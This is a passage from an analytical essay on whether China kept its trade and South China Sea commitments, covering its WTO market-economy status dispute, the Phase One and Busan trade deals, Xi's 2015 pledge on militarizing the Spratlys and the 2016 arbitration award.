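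Barshefsky and Aldonas were both trying to persuade Congress that the terms were tough on China. If they had believed that the United States could use substitute prices indefinitely, they would have had good reason to say so. Instead, they presented the right to use them for fifteen years as the achievement.

In *The Negotiating History of Section 15 of China's Accession Protocol* (2018), Weihuan Zhou reports that the records of the bilateral talks support China's position more directly. On Zhou's account, the two governments meant the 15-year limit to cover the special rules as a whole, and they never discussed the burden of proof. Other WTO members also had to approve the protocol, but Zhou found no public record suggesting they understood the clause differently.

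Under the Vienna Convention, a tribunal interprets a treaty by starting with its words in context. It may use negotiating records to confirm that reading, but can rely on them to determine the meaning only if the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. Zhou therefore had to argue that section 15 was ambiguous. The wording favours the United States and the EU on which parts of the section remained in force, although the negotiating history supports China's account of what the negotiators thought they had agreed. A panel that found the wording clear could rule against China without deciding what Barshefsky had promised.

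### The complaints and the unpublished ruling

China filed WTO complaints against the United States (DS515) and the EU (DS516) on December 12, 2016, the day after Section 15(a)(ii) of its accession protocol expired. It pursued only the complaint against the EU, for which the WTO established a panel in April 2017. The complaint against the United States was still at the consultation stage in January 2019, according to the USCC (2019), a commission that advises Congress on China.

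In October 2017 the Commerce Department reviewed China's status and found that China was still a non-market economy. USTR cited reasons from that review, including state control of banks and land, the Communist Party's role inside companies, and limits on internal migration and independent unions. ICBC's *Rejection Of Market Economy Status Overrides Int'l Laws* reports that, after USTR submitted its arguments to the panel, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of putting domestic standards above international law. The accusation fails on the question of status, because paragraph (d) requires that status be decided under the importing country's own law.

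Under a change to EU law that took effect in December 2017, the EU stopped classing WTO members as market or non-market economies. Its investigators may instead replace the prices and costs of any exporting country where they find that the state has caused "significant distortions". They usually take the replacement figures from a country at a similar level of development, and an exporter can try to show that some of its own costs are undistorted. The European Commission publishes reports on countries where it suspects such distortions, and the first was on China.

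This rule requires the Commission to prove more than the old one did, but the pump factory may still face a normal value of 140. If China was right about section 15, that result looks like circumvention. The new rule also had to comply with the ordinary anti-dumping rules, and it was not certain that it would. In 2016 the EU had lost a case over biodiesel from Argentina, after its investigators rejected producers' recorded costs because Argentine export taxes had made soybeans cheap.

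On March 27, 2019, the DS516 panel completed an interim report, a confidential draft that both sides could comment on. China asked the panel to suspend the case on May 7, according to Miles (2019), and it did so on June 14. Under WTO rules, a panel loses its authority if it is suspended for more than twelve months. China never asked it to resume, and the case lapsed on June 15, 2020, as Alchempro's *PRC drops WTO dispute on market economy status against EU* (2020) reported. The panel never issued a final ruling.

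Journalists learned some of the draft's contents. *China Pulls WTO Suit over Claim to Be a Market Economy* (Miles, 2019) quotes a trade official close to the case as saying that China had lost so much that it "didn't even want the world to see the panel's reasoning". According to Mubasher, the same official said that China would have won something, but that a "huge defeat" on the main claim overshadowed it.

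POLITICO's *China's Losing Fight at the WTO* (2019) is the best evidence because its reporters saw the panel's interim report. In a sentence they quoted, the panel allowed an importing country to set Chinese prices aside if that country found, by "its own positive and objective determination", that market conditions did not prevail in the industry under investigation. POLITICO summarised this as requiring proof before anyone treats China as a market economy. The quoted sentence is more favourable to China than that summary because it places the burden of proof on the importing country. It is close to USTR's argument about the burden of proof but does not support USTR's suggestion that China still had to make the case.

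The draft may not have been the only reason China stopped. Zhou Xin reports in *US-China trade war weighed on Beijing's decision* that analysts also pointed to the trade war with Washington. The United States had also postponed its own WTO case against China over intellectual property. Both explanations can be true, but if China had expected to win, it would probably have waited for the ruling.

### Who broke the promise?

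As of 2026, the United States still treats China as a non-market economy, because under American law the finding stands until the Commerce Department revokes it. The EU still applies its distortions rule to Chinese goods, and the Commission updated its report on China in 2024.

In China's view, both the United States and the EU broke a promise. Some Americans agree. Charnovitz (2018), in *The New WTO Law of Market Economy Status for China*, called the practice of both "WTO-illegal" and protectionist. The United States and the EU would say they kept the commitment, since Section 15(a)(ii) of China's accession protocol expired on time and they had never promised more.

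USTR went further in May 2018 and accused China of breaking its promise to become a market economy. Section 15 does little to support that accusation. Its 15-year limit applies "in any event", and USTR itself had explained to the panel that this phrase allowed for China still not being a market economy by then.

On the available evidence, China's complaint is plausible but unproven, and it is stronger against the United States than against the EU. If the panel's draft was right, an importing country needs its own finding about the industry it is investigating. The EU rewrote its law to require evidence of distortions, while the Commerce Department relies on a finding about the whole country, which may not be enough. No panel has ruled on this. By dropping the European case, China gave up its best chance of a ruling, but Beijing can keep saying the promise was broken without a published decision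 against it.

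## Purchase promises and trade truces with the United States

The United States and China signed the Phase One agreement on January 15, 2020, after Beijing struck the subsidy provisions from the trade deal. The agreement committed China to buy far more from the United States. Purchase promises specify amounts, so anyone with customs data can check them, but the result depends on what is counted.

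### The Phase One purchases

China agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 combined than it would have at its 2017 annual rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) breaks this down into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm goods.

China bought 57 per cent of what it had promised to buy from the United States, or $288.8 billion out of $502.4 billion, according to a tally by Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. Mullen reports the tally in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’*. The Wire China (2022) concluded that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised.

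China bought slightly less than 60 per cent of the total it had promised, and none of the extra. Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentage is misleading. About $302 billion of the total was two more years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China would have reached 60 per cent without buying any more than before. "None of the extra" is the fairer summary because China had promised to buy more.

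China's purchases relative to its targets varied widely by category. They reached 83 per cent of the farm target and, according to FreightWaves, 59 per cent of the target for manufactured goods. Within manufacturing, GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact* reported 39 per cent for cars and 18 per cent for aircraft. The results also depend on which country's trade data is used. For January to May 2021, the South China Morning Post reported that China was at 69 per cent of its target on Chinese import figures and 62 per cent on American export figures.

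China has a good excuse for some of the shortfall. The pandemic stopped most travel, and American sales of travel and education to China fell from $31 billion in 2019 to $11 billion in 2021. Regulators in many countries, including the United States, had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and in 2020 Boeing built only about 40 per cent as many aircraft as the year before. The excuse is weaker for cars, because carmakers had moved production out of the United States when China retaliated against American tariffs.

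China's other excuses are weaker. In its April 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office also cites the price of American rice and the Gulf of Mexico ports that cannot load the largest oil tankers. Chinese negotiators could have learned both facts before they signed. An economist at Oxford Economics warned at the time that the target meant more than doubling American exports to China, so neither government can have thought it would be easy to meet.

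The agreement had a clause for events beyond a party's control, which China never invoked. The white paper presents this as a sign of sincerity, but it also means China missed the targets without asking to be excused. The United States did not use the dispute procedure either, although the procedure allowed a party to take proportionate action if talks failed to settle a complaint within 90 days. China appears to have breached a precise term, though with a partial excuse.

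### Patents, beef and the Chinese counter-charge

China did better on the chapters that required new laws. It amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws in late 2020 and set up a procedure for drug patent disputes in 2021. USTR has acknowledged some of these measures but listed protection of trade secrets from disclosure by officials as unfinished, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *United States Trade Representative 2025 National Trade Estimate Report*. In April 2025, USTR said that China had failed to implement, or had only partly implemented, a number of its intellectual property commitments (National Law Review, 2025). This record resembles the paper compliance that Webster described after WTO rulings.

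China lifted a ban on American beef from older cattle and approved more than 600 American beef businesses as exporters, but it let the licences of hundreds of beef plants expire in 2025. Sales of American beef to China fell below $500 million that year, from a peak of $2.14 billion in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May 2026 China renewed more than 400 of the licences, and the White House announced this as a new achievement, so China was in effect rewarded twice for the same access.

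The white paper claims that China "scrupulously" honoured Phase One. It reports that imports from the United States rose by 10.1 per cent in 2020 and 31.9 per cent in 2021, but not how close they came to the purchase target. Those figures start from 2019, when the trade war had already reduced American sales, whereas the agreement's baseline was 2017.

The white paper also accuses Washington of breaking the agreement. Its best point is about the law Congress passed to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Phase One barred each government from pressuring the other country's firms to transfer technology to its own in connection with an acquisition. American officials would answer that the law protects national security, but the agreement's wording seems to cover a forced sale that includes the technology.

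China's complaint about poultry is weaker. Beijing objects that American officials refused to recognise a Chinese region as free of bird flu, but the clause it quotes required them only to begin evaluating the region's claim. The October 2022 controls on chip exports may well have reduced later trade, but they cannot explain why China missed targets that fell due in December 2021.

USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance with the Phase One deal on October 24, 2025. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to retaliate when another country violates a trade agreement. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) put the purchase commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. The investigation began almost four years after the purchase deadline and six days before Trump met Xi, so it probably served partly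 as leverage. USTR held a hearing that December, and the case was still open in May 2026. On November 20 Greer promised a Section 301 trade review by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) does not identify that review as the Phase One case.

### Two versions of the Busan truce

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, in retaliation for Trump's new tariffs. It announced much wider controls on October 9. These would have required foreign firms to get Chinese approval to export magnets made outside China if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the magnets' value. Trump and Xi met near Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed a one-year truce.

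The United States agreed to cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points and hold off on other increases. It also suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that, in return, China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for American users of rare earths. The White House called this the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".

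A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce described a narrower commitment, saying that China would pause the October controls for a year, Supply Chain Dive reported. China did pause them, and on November 9, 2026 it extended the pause to January 10, 2027. But the licensing system from April 2025 is still in force for all seven elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing has therefore kept this part of the deal as China described it, but only some of it as the United States did, so the dispute is as much about premise 1 as premise 2.

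### Soybeans and other farm goods

The White House also announced that China would buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. Greer said on November 20 that China was meeting its current soybean commitments. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying the same.

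Shipments look worse, with soybean exports to China falling by 33 per cent to 14.5 million tonnes in the American fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026). That year included the two months for which China had supposedly promised 12 million tonnes. But a purchase can mean a contract for beans that ship months later, and by October 29 Chinese buyers had contracted for 8.2 million tonnes of the new crop. China could therefore contract for enough soybeans to meet the 2026 target even if shipments fall short of it.

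The target of 25 million tonnes is also modest. China's purchases fell by 33 per cent to 14.5 million tonnes, which implies that it bought about 21.6 million the year before, so the target is roughly 15 per cent above that. Phase One required much more, and China seems more likely to keep a promise to buy roughly what it would have bought anyway.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on further farm trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods through 2028, on top of the soybeans, with the 2026 amount "prorated". Bloomberg reported that Beijing never formally confirmed the figure and that Washington did not give a start date for the purchase period. China would have to buy about $10 billion in 2026 if the period started on June 1, but little more than $4 billion if it started on October 1.

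China will probably miss the target under most interpretations of it. By early November, its purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low, with no wheat or corn sales reported for the current marketing year. Beef purchases had barely recovered even though Beijing had renewed the permits. Bloomberg attributed this to high American prices and weak Chinese demand.

### Rare earth shipments

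In *Divide and Rule?* (2026), the trade economist Simon Evenett compared Chinese exports of rare earth metals and magnets in the six months after Busan with the same months in the previous four years. He found that China had shipped a quarter more magnets to the world than the average for those earlier periods, with 50 per cent more going to Japan and 36 per cent more to the European Union. The United States received 9 per cent fewer magnets and no yttrium metal.

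Other counts show a larger American shortfall. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy found that magnet shipments to the United States fell by 22 per cent in the year to April 2026, but about half of that year came before the truce. In July, Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reported that shipments for the year so far were 20 per cent below the 2022–2024 average. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in November that American imports of rare earths were still nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America (2026).

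These figures can all be right, since they cover different goods and start from different baselines. Evenett's figures for metals leave out oxides and compounds. He also warns that shipments depend on demand as well as licences, and that China had shipped several metals to the United States only sporadically before. Still, China was sending more magnets to almost every other country, so a general shortage can't explain why the United States, which had negotiated the truce, got fewer. Evenett suggests this may be delayed punishment for the trade war.

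After the May summit, the White House reported only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, without giving a quantity or a date. On November 6, Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Vice Premier He Lifeng to carry out China's commitments on rare earths and farm goods immediately. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

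### When one side waits for the other

The day before that call, China's Ministry of Commerce had said China was open to buying more American farm goods, but only if both governments carried out the tariff cuts they had negotiated. These cuts were the main economic result of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Under the framework, known as "30 for 30", each country would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods.

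Whether such a condition is legitimate depends first on what the parties agreed. Suppose two countries share a lake, and the eastern one promises to run a ferry while the western one promises to dredge the harbour. If the treaty says the ferry starts once the dredging is finished, the eastern country can wait until then without breaking its promise. If each promise has its own date, the eastern country must start the ferry on time even if the harbour hasn't been dredged, unless the western country's failure is serious enough to justify suspending the deal. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a two-party treaty only for a "material" breach by the other side, roughly one that violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A short delay in dredging would rarely qualify.

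The May and September terms look more like political pledges than treaties, so the legal rule applies only by analogy. The Ministry of Commerce included reciprocal tariff cuts in its May 16 account of the summit, and the White House left them out of its own account the next day, as RANE (2026) noted. Beijing therefore didn't invent the connection between the purchases and the tariff cuts in November to excuse poor sales. But announcing two promises together does not make one depend on the other, and the White House presented the $17 billion as unconditional.

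Greer said on November 20 that the United States had made about half of its reductions, that China had not fully made its own, and that he expected both to finish by the end of the year. If he is right, China is waiting for the United States to complete a bargain while its own part is also unfinished. China's own duties make American wheat and corn more expensive there, and it could lower them at any time, though it would lose bargaining power by going first. China's delay on farm goods is therefore defensible for now, but it would become harder to defend if the United States completed its cuts and China still didn't place the orders.

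China has a weaker case for holding back rare earths. Washington lowered tariffs as promised, and Greer says the United States is complying with the truce. Beijing mainly objects to new American controls on chip exports. The published Busan terms suspended the subsidiary rule but did not bar other controls, so the new ones do not clearly breach the truce. China could argue that they circumvent the suspension if they restrict the same companies in another way.

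Greer defended the measures by saying that they close loopholes, apply to some 20 to 25 countries and leave chips available under licence. Chinese officials similarly defend their rare earth controls as a licensing system, not a ban. Both defences are weak unless the governments actually issue the licences, and American buyers of rare earths seem to have received too few.

Washington also makes its own performance conditional. According to Greer, the two governments had earlier agreed to extend the truce twice, by six months each time, but after the September meeting they settled on two months because of concerns about compliance. He said any extension beyond January 10 depends largely on the volume and pace of rare earth shipments. If that is a fair response to slow deliveries, Beijing does not breach its commitment merely by attaching a condition to its farm purchases.

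## Xi Jinping's 2015 statement on militarizing the Spratly Islands

On September 25, 2015, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China did not intend to pursue militarization in the Spratly Islands. Whether China broke that pledge depends on what "militarization" means, which Xi did not define and the Chinese and U.S. governments have never agreed on. This makes the pledge harder to assess than a promise to buy soybeans, where the two governments may dispute shipping dates but agree on what the product is.

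### The reefs and the claimants

The Spratlys are more than 100 small islands and reefs in the southern part of the South China Sea. China, Vietnam and Taiwan claim all of them, and the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim some (Lendon, *Vietnam is taking a leaf out of China's playbook*). All of these governments except Brunei keep forces there. China arrived late, in 1988, when its forces killed dozens of Vietnamese personnel in a clash over one reef and then garrisoned several other reefs.

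In 2013 China began dredging sand and coral and piling it on the seven reefs it held. By 2017 it had created 3,500 acres of land, according to CSIS's *The Ripple Effects of Vietnam’s Island-Building in the South China Sea*. The three largest new islands, at Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief Reefs, each have a runway about three kilometres long.

Chinese officials insisted during the summer of 2015 that the dredging was over. Two days before Xi spoke, CNAS's *American Strategy in the South China Sea* (2015) reported that dredging was continuing at Mischief and Subi Reefs and that China might be building as many as three Spratly airstrips. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a CSIS project that studies satellite images, wrote in *Xi in Washington* that it had also spotted dredgers at Fiery Cross Reef. The CNAS essay's subtitle urged governments to define "militarization".

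### What Xi said

According to the official White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama spoke first and said he had raised concerns about land reclamation, construction and "the militarization of disputed areas". Xi replied through an interpreter that the islands of the South China Sea had been Chinese since ancient times, that China's building work in the "South—Nansha Islands" did not target any country, and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization."

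Nansha is the Chinese name for the Spratlys. The interpreter seems to have started to say "South China Sea" and then corrected the phrase. The correction matters because the wider name would have included the Paracels, an island group further north that China has held in full since 1974. The rest of the English translation is accurate. The Chinese phrase was 无意搞军事化 (*wuyi gao junshihua*), and *wuyi* means "have no intention of", so the sentence promises just as little in the original Chinese.

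Xi used firmer language a few sentences later, when he said that the two governments "will not engage in" online theft of intellectual property. Obama had already announced that pledge as a common understanding, but he announced none about the islands. The official Chinese account of the talks, in Science and Technology Daily's *习近平同奥巴马举行会谈* (2015), lists what the two leaders agreed and then adds that they exchanged views on the South China Sea, but it does not mention militarization.

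Other people soon made the statement stronger. By November, The Diplomat's *Military Facilities Aren't Militarization in the South China Sea* (2015) described Xi as saying that China would "never" militarize the South China Sea. According to Pacific Forum, an Asian summit that month also seemed to widen the statement's scope. Critics who quote a promise about the whole sea are therefore quoting a later version.

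In October 2017, however, Yao Wen, a deputy director general at the Foreign Ministry, told Asian journalists that "China will never seek militarization of South China Sea", as Interaksyon's *‘No militarization of South China Sea’* (2017) reported. Yao was much less senior than Xi, but he made a flat promise about the future that included the Paracels. His statement supports the critics' case better than Xi's sentence, which they usually quote.

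### The Foreign Ministry's explanation

China had said before Xi's visit that the islands would have a military use. On April 9, 2015, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying named military defence as one of their purposes, according to AMTI's *On the Defensive, China Explains Purposes of Land Reclamation*. In June, another spokesman, Lu Kang, also cited "necessary military defense", DW reported.

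On October 14, less than three weeks after the press conference, a reporter asked Hua about American and Australian calls not to militarize the reefs. Hua replied that the construction was mostly for civilian needs but would include some necessary military facilities. She said these would be purely defensive, limited, and suited to the security environment around the reefs, so there was no "militarization". *外交部:南沙岛礁建设服务民事需求 不存在“军事化”问题* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2015) gives the Chinese wording. gCaptain's *China Says Island Building Protects Distant Reefs* reported that in November Vice Foreign Minister Liu Zhenmin said China had to build military facilities to protect the reefs because they were so far from the mainland.

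So the ministry distinguished military facilities from militarization without saying where one became the other. Its only real test was the security environment, which sets almost no limit, because the amount of weaponry Beijing considers suitable rises if it decides that the waters have become more dangerous.

### What China deployed

The runways were ready before the hangars. Two Chinese airliners landed on Fiery Cross on January 6, 2016, according to a marine news digest from Peking University (2016). By that summer, satellite images showed hangars under construction on Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief reefs. AMTI estimated that each reef would soon have space for 24 fighter jets and a few larger aircraft. The New York Times covered the construction in *New Photos Cast Doubt on China's Vow Not to Militarize Disputed Islands*.

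In December 2016 AMTI published images of hexagonal structures on all seven islands. It identified what appeared to be large anti-aircraft guns and close-in weapons systems, which are rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles and aircraft at short range. Beijing replied that the deployment had "nothing to do with militarisation", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says weapons deployed in the South China Sea* (2016).

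On May 2, 2018, the American broadcaster CNBC, citing people with direct knowledge of US intelligence reports, reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief reefs within the previous 30 days. The anti-ship missile, the YJ-12B, can hit a vessel almost 300 nautical miles away. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying did not deny the report and said that countries with no aggressive intent had nothing to fear. Later that month, the Pentagon disinvited China from a large naval exercise.

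Admiral John Aquilino, then the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Associated Press in March 2022 that China had fully militarized at least those three islands with missiles, laser and jamming equipment, and fighter jets. An American commander is not a neutral witness, but his description fits the satellite images and China's refusal to deny what it had installed.

China's newest large project is in the Paracels. By July 2026 it had turned Antelope Reef into an island nearly six kilometres long, with a straight stretch of coast that could take a runway, according to AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026). Chinese state media describe a site for weather forecasting and research, while outside analysts expect a military base. Ding Duo, a Chinese scholar, wrote in China Daily that the purpose was "peaceful and constructive",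 not militarization. Xi's 2015 statement does not cover Antelope Reef, but officials gave much the same explanation for the Spratlys before China deployed missiles there, which is a good reason to doubt it here.

### What Vietnam and others have built

Vietnam has also been building in the Spratlys. In 2016 it lengthened its only runway there from under 2,500 feet to 3,300 and began building two large hangars, according to AFP's *Vietnam extends runway on island claimed by China* (2016). It started dredging on a large scale in 2021. By the spring of 2026 it had created about 2,771 acres of land and had 15 harbours finished or under construction, according to AMTI's *Keeping Score*. That acreage is roughly four-fifths of what China created in the Spratlys.

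Whether Vietnam is catching up with China in land reclamation depends on the area counted. Pollock and Symon (2026), in *Could Vietnam's new South China Sea bases open a 'Pandora's box'*, describe Vietnam's reclamation in the Spratlys as fast surpassing China's. The experts in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite pics reveal Vietnamese construction boom in disputed Spratly chain* (2026) say Vietnam cannot catch up. AMTI's totals account for most of the difference because they include Antelope Reef, which brings China's total to about 5,460 acres across the South China Sea.

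Other claimants also have bases in the Spratlys. In the late 1990s, the Philippines had 595 marines with heavy artillery on eight of the islands. This weakens the claim that China brought armed forces to an unarmed archipelago, but China is still responsible for its own statement, which no other claimant made.

### Three readings of the statement

One reading is that Xi promised to put no military equipment on the islands at all. This is close to the dictionary sense of militarization. RUSI's *Defining Militarisation* quotes the Oxford definition, which includes supplying a place with soldiers and other military resources. If Xi meant this, China broke the pledge by December 2016, when the guns appeared. But this reading is hard to believe, because Chinese soldiers were living on the reefs as he spoke, and the Foreign Ministry had twice that year described military defence as one of the purposes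 of the new islands. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* rejects it for a similar reason, since every occupier of a Spratly feature had kept some military presence there since 1956. The article says Xi more likely meant that China would not be the first to organize its forces there for a fight.

The pledge can also be read as a promise to put no offensive weapons on the islands. This reading fits the October explanation better, and it is probably what a hopeful American official would have understood. It allows short-range guns that shoot at incoming missiles. The hangars are ambiguous, because fighters can defend an island or attack a fleet. The anti-ship missiles of 2018 are much harder to reconcile with the pledge, because their range of almost 300 nautical miles threatens ships nowhere near the island, even though a Chinese officer could correctly say that armies have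 always defended coasts with weapons that sink ships. On this reading, China had broken the pledge by the spring of 2018. The Pentagon also called the missiles a violation of the pledge in its 2019 report to Congress on the Chinese military.

Taken literally, Xi's statement described only what China intended when he spoke in September 2015, so later deployments could not break it. It could still have been false when he made it, and the best evidence of that would be preparations already under way by then.

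The hangars come nearest to showing that Xi lied. They were going up on three reefs within a year of the press conference, next to runways already under construction when he spoke, so somebody had probably planned them by then. The missiles came two and a half years later, and Chinese leaders could just as well have decided on them after he spoke. The leaders may also have sincerely considered fighter hangars "necessary defence". In that case Xi did not lie, but he must have known that his hosts understood the word "militarization" differently.

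In *What Are China's Leaders Saying About the South China Sea?*, Stanford scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro cites the statement as part of Xi's "reputation for dishonesty". The Asan Forum's *Dreaming Big, Acting Big*, published in autumn 2015, had called it an "ambiguous statement of intent". The earlier description is more accurate, but the ambiguity does little to excuse Xi, who had just heard Obama complain about militarization and could have said that China would arm the islands.

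The case that Xi broke a pledge is reasonable but not conclusive, and it depends on reading his statement as ruling out offensive weapons. Some critics weaken the case by citing deployments in the Paracels, which Xi had not mentioned. Secretary of State John Kerry was among those who doubted Xi's word on that basis in early 2016.

### China's defence and the American reply

Beijing mainly argues that the islands are Chinese territory and that any state may defend its territory. In February 2016 Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei cited sovereign states' right to self-preservation and self-defence under international law. In January 2018 the ministry again defended "necessary defense facilities", this time on Fiery Cross (Philstar, *China defends 'peaceful construction' of defense facilities on Fiery Cross*, 2018).

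China also argues that the United States is the one militarizing the sea, by sending warships and aircraft past the reefs. In *South China Sea Militarization*, Wang and Peng (2016) complain that American officials and officers built a chain of definitions in order to find China guilty. The United States has also gained access to Philippine bases, including one on Palawan, the large island nearest the Spratlys, so China has some reason to feel watched.

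American officials reply that the United States claims none of the islands and that its ships only pass through, while a missile battery stays in place. Obama had told Xi that American forces would "sail, fly, and operate anywhere that international law allows". The dates also weaken China's case, because the first American patrol within 12 nautical miles of one of the new islands took place on October 27, 2015, almost two weeks after the Foreign Ministry had announced military facilities. Mastro, in *Beijing's Line on the South China Sea*, thinks China's denials look a lot like gaslighting.

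The self-defence argument also depends on China owning the reefs. Rival claimants dispute its ownership of every one, and an international tribunal has ruled that no state can own Mischief Reef.

### The 2002 declaration

China made a more formal commitment about the South China Sea in November 2002, when it signed the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The declaration is also a political pledge, which the governments settled for after failing to agree on a stricter code. They undertook to show self-restraint in activities that would "complicate or escalate disputes". The one example they gave was not settling people on features that were then uninhabited. They also agreed to resolve their disputes by negotiation and to work towards a code of conduct.

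In 2015 the Philippines accused China of violating the declaration by building islands, and China rejected the accusation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Remarks on the Philippines' Allegation* (2015), a Philippine spokesman said Manila's own airstrip was different because Manila had built it before 2002 and had only maintained it since.

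China kept to the one specific example, since it already had garrisons on the seven reefs it enlarged. But it does not seem to have kept the general promise of self-restraint, because it is hard to see how anyone could add 3,500 acres and three military runways to a disputed archipelago without complicating the dispute. If this counts as a broken pledge, Vietnam also broke it by adding 2,771 acres.

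### Scarborough Shoal in 2012

Scarborough Shoal is a ring-shaped reef about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island of Luzon, well north of the Spratlys. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there. Chinese patrol ships intervened, and the resulting standoff lasted about two months.

In the American and Philippine account, Kurt Campbell, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, met the Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying in Virginia that June and arranged for China and the Philippines to withdraw their ships. Philippine ships left in the middle of the month, as bad weather approached. The Chinese ships stayed or soon came back, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. Philippine officials have called this a betrayal.

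Beijing denies that it made any such agreement, and neither government has produced a signed text. A Philippine senator, Antonio Trillanes, was running a separate back channel to Beijing at the time, which made misunderstandings about what had been settled more likely. Fu may well have agreed only to put the proposal to Beijing, and Campbell may have taken that as a promise.

This case does not show that China broke a commitment, because nobody has established what China promised. Critics can still say that China exploited the confusion, which would be underhanded, since it ended up with the shoal.

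### The 2016 award

The loss of the shoal led the Philippines to begin an arbitration against China in January 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a binding treaty that both countries had ratified. China refused to take part but published its objections, which the five arbitrators treated as a plea that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction.

China objected that the real dispute was about who owned the islands, which the convention doesn't regulate. It said the case was otherwise about drawing maritime boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006, as the convention allows. It also said the Philippines had already promised, partly in the 2002 declaration, to settle the matter by negotiation.

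The tribunal ruled in October 2015 that it could hear at least part of the case. The Philippines had asked what rights an island of a given kind would carry, not who owned any island. Deciding whether a rock is entitled to a 200-mile economic zone is also different from drawing a line between two overlapping zones. The tribunal held that the 2002 declaration was a political document and did not bar arbitration.

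China's boundary objection has some merit, because a ruling on which features generate maritime zones would do much to settle where the boundaries lie. But under the convention, the tribunal decides disputes over its own jurisdiction, a rule China accepted when it ratified the treaty in 1996. *South China Sea News Update No. 33* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2015) reports that Hong Lei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said in December 2015 that only the Chinese people could decide China's territorial sovereignty. The Philippines, however, had been careful not to ask the tribunal to rule on sovereignty.

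On July 12, 2016, the tribunal ruled almost entirely for the Philippines. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over the resources inside its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the South China Sea. It also found that no feature in the Spratlys could generate an exclusive economic zone in its natural state. Mischief Reef was naturally under water at high tide, so no state could claim it as territory, and it lay in the Philippines' economic zone. China had therefore violated Philippine rights by building there. The tribunal ruled that China had also unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal, but it did not decide who owned the shoal.

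Xi's White House statement, which had won some goodwill in Washington, played a small part in China's loss in the arbitration at The Hague. China had excluded disputes about military activities from arbitration, which could have kept its construction at Mischief Reef out of the case. But the tribunal declined to call the work military when China itself had denied at the highest level that it was, and it cited Xi's remarks among others.

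China declared the award null and void. Under the convention, an award is final and binding on both parties even if one refuses to take part, so China's rejection is a much clearer breach of a commitment than anything in Xi's press conference. Other powers have also ignored tribunals. China let Filipino fishermen return to waters around Scarborough in late 2016, after a friendlier Philippine president visited Beijing, but it did not accept the award and later restricted them again.

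China says the Philippines broke its promise. The contents page of the white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in response, *中国坚持通过谈判解决中国与菲律宾在南海的有关争议*, describes negotiation as a commitment between the two countries and the arbitration as an act of bad faith. This argument is less persuasive because China treated the 2002 declaration's clause on negotiation as binding on the Philippines while building islands despite the clause on restraint.

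### The code of conduct talks

At the 2015 press conference Xi also supported "an early conclusion" of talks on the code of conduct that the 2002 declaration had called for. More than eleven years later, the talks have not concluded. In 2023 China and ASEAN agreed to finish by 2026, but they will miss that date too, according to Gomez (2026), in *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact*.

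By mid-November 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the code's paragraphs. According to *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026), they had also settled how the code would relate to the 2002 declaration, which will be its foundation. They have not agreed on whether the code will be legally binding, what area it will cover or how to define its sensitive terms. The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, thought the work might need another five or six months, which would extend it into Singapore's chairmanship of ASEAN in 2027.

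Counting the missed date as a Chinese breach would be unfair, because China and ASEAN set it together and Lazaro blamed a lack of time and differences among the ASEAN members as well as with China. Some Filipinos are content to wait. Aries Arugay of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told Cepeda that a weak code could restrict the Philippines and other claimants without restraining China much.

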